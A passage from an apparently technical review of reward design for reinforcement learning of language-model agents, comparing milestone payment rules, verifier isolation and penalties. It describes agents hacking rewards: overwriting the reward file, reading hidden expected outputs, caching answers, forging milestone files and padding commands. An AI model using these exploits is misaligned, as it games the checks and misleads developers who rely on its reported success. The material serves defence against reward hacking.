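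A state-based scorer can still give credit for form. When Hu and colleagues graded 192 rollouts of the retail task, they gave the lowest level of progress, 0.05, to a readable database with part of the right table structure. It isn't obvious how this fits with the rule that a minimal output in the right format scores 0. The credit is worth only about 0.01 at λ = 0.25, and their training doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. A developer using ordinary GRPO, which does, would have more reason to worry about it.

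### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Zeng and colleagues copy the agent's workspace into a separate container and grade it there, to keep the agent away from the answers and the score. The verifier rebuilds everything from the source code instead of using any compiled program the agent left behind. It runs that code under a user account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward file, and stops all the agent's processes before calculating the reward. If the build fails or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, the reward is 0, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests stop early.

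Zeng and colleagues arrived at some of these rules by attacking their own verifiers. In one early version, a background process left by the agent's code overwrote the reward file with a 1. In another, the submitted code read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. A cached answer made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They blocked each attack and then confirmed that the reference solutions still passed. Even careful designers can overlook such flaws, and these examples don't show how many remain.

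Some of their checks also read the task state directly instead of a proxy for it. In tasks that upgrade a website to a newer version of the Rails framework, the verifier starts the site and reads the version from the running program, because a check of the configuration file would pass as soon as the agent edited one line. An agent could also use the configuration to silence warnings about outdated code, so the verifier records them inside the running program.

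Thaman measured the effect of restrictions like these on finished models. The hardened version of his benchmark limited which files agents could open, protected the grading code, enforced strict output formats, verified each step and randomised intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Used alone, protecting the grading code cut exploits by 41.5% and limiting file access cut them by 36.9%, so no single measure accounted for most of the reduction.

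Part of that fall is automatic, because Thaman counts opening the grader's private files as an exploit and the hardened version removes those files. But the change also led some agents to do the real task. When o3 could no longer find the stored answers to the log-search task, it searched the log and solved the task.

The success rate didn't change here, whereas honest attempts lost 11 points on Terminal Bench. This is probably because Thaman mostly removed access that honest work didn't need, while the fixers in the hacker-fixer loop added requirements that honest work could fail. This suggests isolating the grader before tightening the tests.

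Telling the agent not to cheat is a poor substitute for fixing the checks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and had a program flag every use. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common in all five models tested but did not stop them. Hacking also became more common as the games got harder. Thaman likewise found that exploit rates rose on harder versions of his tasks, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit on easy tasks can therefore miss behaviour that appears on hard ones.

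The largest record of attempts against a hardened grader comes from Desai and colleagues. Before releasing their projects, they had an agent try to cheat on each one. They then ran 13 combinations of model and agent software on every project, 1,300 rollouts in all, while scanning for forbidden programs and, on some projects, cutting off internet access. They reviewed each rollout with help from a language model. In 13.8% of rollouts, the agent did something that looked like an attempted exploit, and in 132 rollouts (10.2%) it submitted work containing a clear bypass. None of the 132 earned any reward. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its rollouts, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%.

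This is good evidence that the defences stopped the bypasses the reviewers recognised. But if an agent had fooled both the verifier and the reviewers, its rollout would have counted as an honest success, and Desai and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers miss a bypass. The reward was also all or nothing, so an agent that forged four milestones and failed the last test would have earned 0. Under a milestone potential, it could have kept most of the shaping reward. The result therefore supports their strict verifiers more than milestone checks built in the same way.

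### Tasks without a hidden answer

Hu and colleagues can compare every intermediate state with the correct one because they created the correct answers themselves. Once someone has written the generator for a type of task, producing each new task takes a median of 30 seconds of computing time and no language model. But they had to leave out open-ended requests to improve something and tasks that depend on live services, because a program can't determine the right answers to those in advance. A developer whose agent reconciles a real company's invoices has no record of which payment settles which invoice, since producing that record is the agent's job.

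Sometimes an existing reference can take its place. Zeng and colleagues build their checks from published specifications, official test suites and recordings of how the original software behaved. For the real invoices, the developer could use past months that accountants have reconciled, though the accountants may have made mistakes. This covers the final matches but maybe not the steps in between, since old accounts rarely record how someone arrived at the matches.

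Other tasks leave no trace to check. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent has to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that no verifier can fix this without different infrastructure. The developer can leave such a milestone out of the potential or accept that an agent can fake it.

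It also remains unclear how much a hidden answer improves training. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write verifiers using only what the agent could see, and trained their 9-billion-parameter model with pass/fail rewards from those verifiers. The average score was 0.24, compared with 0.25 for pass/fail rewards from the hidden world, which is no real difference on 18 tasks. Training did discard 88% of the groups under the model-written verifiers, which wasted much of the computing time. The visible benefit of the hidden world came from its progress rewards, and the model-written verifiers had none to compare with those. The experiments don't show whether a set of state checks that was easier to build but partly wrong would have done nearly as well.

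## Changing how milestones are paid

Developers can't always replace a weak check with a better one. If they keep it, the rule for rewarding milestones still determines how much reward an agent gets for a false pass, and whether it gets any for honest work that falls short.

The table compares six alternatives with the usual rule for agents, which is to keep the final potential. It uses the original invoice checks with λ = 0.25 and no discounting. The forger passes all three checks (Φ = 1), the honest agent passes only the file check (Φ = 0.3), and both fail the strict verifier.

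| Payment rule | Forged rollout | Honest partial progress | Group in which every rollout fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the final potential | 0.25 | 0.075 | The forgery ranks first |
| Set the final potential to zero | 0 | 0 | All totals are equal, so there is no ranking |
| Pay milestones only if the strict verifier passes | 0 | 0 | All totals are equal, so there is no ranking |
| Re-run every check on the final state | 0.25 if the forged files remain | 0.075 if the report remains | The forgery ranks first if its files remain |
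| Cap milestone reward at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.015 | The forgery still ranks first |
| Use doubtful checks only for penalties | 0, or less if a check detects the forgery | 0, or less after a false alarm | Rollouts rank by detected faults, so an idle one can come first |
| Fade milestone reward out during training | 0.25 at first, 0 later | 0.075 at first, 0 later | The forgery ranks first early on, then there is no ranking |

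### Paying nothing for failure

Setting the final potential to zero, including on rollouts that run out of budget, removes the reward for forging milestones. Under basic GRPO, it also removes every other effect of the milestones, because GRPO compares whole-rollout totals, and these are now the same as they would be without milestone checks. Classical shaping helps learners that estimate the value of each state, which GRPO doesn't do.

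Crediting each turn with the rewards still to come, as Hu and colleagues do, doesn't restore the ranking. Once the forger has its three files, it will later lose 0.25, so its remaining turns get less credit than the same turns in other rollouts. An agent that has made real progress faces the same kind of deduction. The deduction depends only on the files that exist before the turn, not on what the agent does next, so on average it doesn't favour one action over another, but it adds noise in a small group.

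Rewarding milestones only after success at least lets training distinguish between rollouts that pass. *HaPRL* (2026), a method for training visual search agents, multiplies a score for search quality by 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lucky guess earns less than a well-supported answer.

A forged milestone can still earn reward under this rule if the agent also completes the task. An invoice agent that matches everything correctly by hand, without writing a script, has Φ = 0.6 and earns 1.15. Adding an empty script raises its reward to 1.25. If every rollout in the group passes, GRPO divides the remaining reward differences by their small spread, so training can push hard towards writing the empty script. The harm is limited because the invoices are still matched correctly.

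The larger drawback comes at the start of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes agents that earned reward for individual steps on web pages and learned to fill in fields forever without submitting. It also warns that a strict gate on those rewards "overcorrects", because an agent that always fails then earns nothing.

Giving the milestone reward after partial success is a possible compromise, but the agent may learn only the part that earns the reward. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to write a test that exposes a bug and to predict the correct output. The model achieved both on 24.0% of problems when either success made it eligible for a reward for good reasoning, and on 27.7% when eligibility required both. When eligibility required neither,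 the model could earn the reward for degenerate reasoning that didn't support its test.

*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a still looser gate for agents that repair code. The outcome reward was −2 for never submitting, −1 for submitting no changes, 0 for a patch that failed the tests and 10 for one that passed. The agent could also earn smaller rewards along the way, including 0.1 for each correctly formatted step. The gate withheld these smaller rewards unless the agent submitted a patch, but the patch didn't have to pass the tests.

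Without the gate, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks on which the agent submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps. This is unsurprising because the agent gained as much reward from twenty formatted steps as from submitting a failed patch instead of never submitting. With the gate, the share rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps. But the agent changed the code on only 22.4% of tasks, up from 19.6% before training, and the share it fixed stayed at 0.2%. The gate prevented the collapse in submissions, but the agent mostly learned to submit, which alone reduced its penalty from −2 to −1.

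### Two corrections that keep correct answers on top

A developer can keep the milestone scores of failed attempts but adjust them so that no failed attempt earns the highest reward. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, using about 84,000 existing answers to 5,750 exam questions. Before adjustment, each line of reasoning scored 1 if it was good and −1 if it was poor, and a correct final answer earned 1. A long, plausible wrong answer could therefore earn more than a short correct one.

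For each question, they found the answer with the highest total reward and compared the others with it. The percentages are shares of all the answers.

| How the line scores enter the reward | Wrong answers with the top total | Correct answers below the top total |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| As differences between lines (DELTA) | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| After subtracting the answer's mean score (GRM) | 0% | 0% |
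| After an adjustment that depends on correctness (ADOPS) | 0% | 0% |

Differencing helps, since about 21% of the answers with the top total are wrong, compared with about 30% when the scores are unchanged. It looks worse than leaving the scores alone, but it also produces far more ties for first place, with 65.1% of answers having the top total instead of 10.6%. A sum of differences still leaves a score at one end, much as a final potential stays in an agent's return.

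GRM, short for generalized reward matching, removes that leftover. If line t has score Fₜ and the mean over the answer's T lines is F̄, the new reward is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄.

These rewards add up to zero for every answer, because

ΣF′ₜ = ΣFₜ − T·F̄ = ΣFₜ − ΣFₜ = 0.

A wrong answer with line scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1 has a mean of 0.5, so its lines receive rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. In a wrong answer with four good lines, each line receives 0. Both totals are 0, so GRM can't rank failed rollouts by total return, and basic GRPO again gets no signal from a group in which every rollout fails.

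Crediting each line with only the rewards from that line onwards produces a ranking but breaks the protection. Suppose two wrong answers both begin with two good lines, then one ends with two more good lines and the other with two poor ones. From the third line onwards, the first earns 0 and the second earns −2, although both totals are 0. If the second answer were correct, it would earn −1 from that point, which is still less than the first answer earns for being wrong. This happens because the later lines change the mean, and therefore what the earlier lines earned, but this form of credit leaves the earlier lines out. A developer who uses GRM should therefore credit whole rollouts.

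ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping) uses the outcome to adjust the line scores. Let U* be the highest line-score total a correct answer can get, or zero if that total is negative. ADOPS raises every correct answer's line-score total to U*, so each earns 1 + U*. It lowers a wrong answer's total only if it is at least 1 + U*, and then sets it to 1 + U* − ε, where ε is tiny. If U* is 2, a correct answer with a line-score total of −1 earns 3, a wrong answer with 4 earns just under 3, and a wrong answer with 1 keeps its 1.

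Unlike GRM, ADOPS can still rank failures, but it may also rank a failure with forged milestones above an honest one. ADOPS guarantees that a correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one, but the gap can be tiny, which causes a further problem in GRPO. If a correct answer has a reward of 3 and a wrong one has 2.999, they get almost the same advantage, so training encourages both.

The zeros in the table confirm what the formulas guarantee. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model on these rewards, so the table doesn't show whether either correction helps a model learn.

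### Withdrawing credit and limiting it

Re-running the checks at the end matters most when developers treat milestones as permanent. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but can still change which rollouts get the highest reward. If the invoice agent creates an empty report, collects the bonus and then deletes the file, a final check detects that the file is missing and removes the bonus.

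A final check also limits accidental errors. With permanent credit, every extra call to an unreliable judge gives the agent another chance of a false pass, while with a final check only one call counts. But if the agent has found text that reliably fools the judge, that text will pass the final check too.

Rewarding changes in a potential based on the current files makes this withdrawal automatic, because the potential falls when a file disappears. *ViStep-RL* (2026) compared this with rewarding the current potential at every step, using a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images. Agents rewarded for changes completed 25.8% of 500 tasks, while agents rewarded for the current potential completed 22.6%. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.0 to 5.6 points. Letting milestones count before their prerequisites were met lowered the completion rate less, from 25.8% to 25.2%.

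Withdrawing credit can also penalize honest work, as when an agent builds a temporary table, uses it correctly and deletes it before submitting. The developer then has to check a result that remains, such as correct totals. In a reward machine, the developer also has to withdraw whatever a false event unlocked. If an empty report allowed the agent to earn the delivery reward, taking back only the credit for the report leaves the agent with most of the gain.

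A cap limits how much a lasting forgery can earn. Hu and colleagues' λ of 0.25 is already such a cap, but to make honest work better than forging on average, the cap may have to be much lower. With the invoice checks, honest work that succeeds with probability p earns more than forging only if

p > 0.7λ / (1 + 0.7λ),

where 0.7 is the difference in Φ between the forger and the honest failure. If honest work succeeds 1% of the time, λ has to be below about 0.014.

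A smaller λ makes no difference in a group where every attempt fails, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. If the developer instead keeps λ at 0.25 but caps the total milestone reward at 0.075, the forger and the honest agent with an incomplete report earn the same milestone reward. But an honest agent that also writes a genuine summary earns no more than either of them.

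### Penalties for suspicious steps

Turning a bonus into a penalty doesn't help by itself. If the developer subtracts 0.075 for a missing report instead of adding 0.075 for a report, every total falls by the same amount, and the change cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Penalties help when the check detects signs of bad behaviour, because avoiding the penalty gives an agent no advantage over one that never misbehaved.

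In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) added penalties of this kind after considering how agents could exploit their milestone rewards. Their agent writes a plan for a coding or command-line task. A language model then turns the plan into formal stages in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, with conditions the agent has to meet at each stage. Programs check some of the conditions, and a language model judges the rest. A condition might require repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, but an agent could appear to meet it by running the same test command several times.

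Six rules flag steps that look like padding. They cover a third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing, commands or scripts that only print fixed text, turns without an action, and commands repeated within a stage when the agent has changed nothing. A flagged step can lower the reward, but avoiding a flag never adds to it.

The reward for a step starts at 1 if the rollout succeeds and −1 if it fails. Meeting the stage's conditions adds 0.5 in a successful rollout or 0.2 in a failed one, and missing them subtracts the same amount. A flagged step earns at most −1. The stage rewards and penalties apply only in groups where no rollout passes or at least 75% pass. In other groups, the reward depends on the outcome alone.

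The deterrent varies between groups because a flag removes much less reward in a failed rollout. It lowers the reward for a step in a completed stage from 1.5 to −1 if the rollout succeeds, but only from −0.8 to −1 if it fails. In a failed rollout, honest steps earn −1.2 if their stage did not meet its conditions, so a flagged command in a stage the judge wrongly marked complete still earns more. The 0.2 coefficient also cancels out in a group where every rollout fails, because the rewards are −1.2, −1 and −0.8 and training divides by their spread.

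In practice, the penalties helped a lot. Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without them, keeping the stage rewards in both runs. The model trained with penalties fixed 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 49.4% without penalties and 44.0% before training. It also made almost no repeated commands, whereas without penalties these rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level. The stage rewards therefore improved the model even when it exploited them.

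An agent could probably evade some of the rules, for example by making a trivial edit between repeated tests. Penalties for padding also don't correct the judge's other mistakes. When another language model reviewed 5,912 stage rewards, it disagreed with 4.84% of them, often because the judge had seen only part of a long record.

### Fading the reward out

Early in training, even a flawed milestone can teach an agent to use its tools. Once the agent sometimes succeeds, the developer may be able to drop the milestone. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for doing this, called policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*.

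PIES estimates future reward from the task and future reward from the advice separately. The agent uses both estimates to choose actions, but multiplies the advice estimate by a coefficient ζ that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, reaching zero after C episodes. From then on, only the task's reward guides the agent. In experiments, agents given misleading advice still reached the best policy, and good advice sped up learning.

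They developed PIES after finding an error in an earlier method that turned arbitrary advice into a changing potential. That method could alter the best policy, and when they corrected it, good advice no longer sped up learning. PIES does better because it lets the advice influence behaviour for a limited time. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that neither PIES nor GRM beat an ordinary exploration bonus on a much harder task, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are very rare.

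PIES can remove the advice's influence completely because it keeps the two estimates separate. GRPO changes the model itself, so a habit of forging can persist after the reward that produced it is gone. This is especially true if every invoice rollout still forges when the milestone reward reaches zero, because training then has no honest rollout to compare them with.

Where the developer applies the coefficient λ also matters. If λ multiplies the milestone reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an all-fail group has almost the same advantages at λ = 0.001 as at 0.25. Lowering λ gradually then has little effect on these groups until λ is close to zero, when the milestone signal ends fairly abruptly. Applying λ after the division avoids this.

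In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A language model scored each turn, and the weight on those scores either stayed at 0.5 for all 50 training updates or fell to zero between updates 20 and 30. In "Fine Cut", the longest of their four kinds of task, the agent adds sound and transitions.

| Training reward | Score on all tasks | Score on Fine Cut |
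|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Turn scores at a fixed weight | Below 0.413 | 0.239 |
| Turn scores faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 |

With the fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks and made more redundant tool calls. Fading the weight prevented much of this decline and kept the early benefit. The final result also earned partial credit on these tasks, so the agent could still learn from it after the fade. An agent that almost never passes a strict verifier would have little to learn from at that point.

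*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a reward based on tool calls. Without the reward, a 32-billion-parameter model stopped writing code after early errors. With a constant reward, it made so many tool calls that it ran out of room to submit an answer. A fading reward avoided both problems.

### Why developers still pay for failure

Rules that give failed rollouts no reward also discard real differences between them. Hu and colleagues measured these differences on 12 versions of the retail data task, with eight rollouts per version from the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and eight from the trained one. All 192 rollouts scored 0 on the strict verifier, so the model would have learned nothing from any of the 24 groups.

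The progress scores varied within every group. Some rollouts ended at 0.26, with every table partly loaded. Others ended at 0.69, with the table structure and sales records complete, and some reached 0.78, 0.90 or 1. The trained model's 96 rollouts also all failed, so these measurements show that there was progress to reward but don't show that rewarding it led to finished work.

The evidence that this ranking improves training is weaker. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.29 with progress rewards and 0.25 without them. Over the 18 tasks, that difference totals 0.72, less than the full score for one task. Hu and colleagues also used a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the result varies between training runs.

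The saving in computing time is larger. A training step averaged 9.0 GPU-hours with progress rewards and 16.7 without them, probably because the strict-only run discarded many more groups and had to sample replacements. A developer might reasonably keep the rewards for this reason alone if the checks are hard to fool.

When checks are easy to forge, no payment rule can keep this benefit and remove the risk, because the rule receives only the checks' results. If it ranks an honest failure with a report above a rollout with nothing, it also ranks a rollout with an empty report above the one with nothing. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the average process score of the wrong answers, so failures gain nothing as a group, but the wrong answer with the highest score still ranks first among them.

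Developers don't have to use the same rule for every check, though. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding progress that a program can verify in the task state, but giving bonuses for things like efficiency only when the task succeeds. With the rewritten checks, the invoice developer could reward the script and the report even in failed rollouts, but reward the summary only after the strict verifier passes. A script that handles 80% of invoices correctly, together with its report, would then earn 0.14 in a failed rollout. An agent that counted the invoices, wrote the number in a summary and submitted an empty script would earn nothing.
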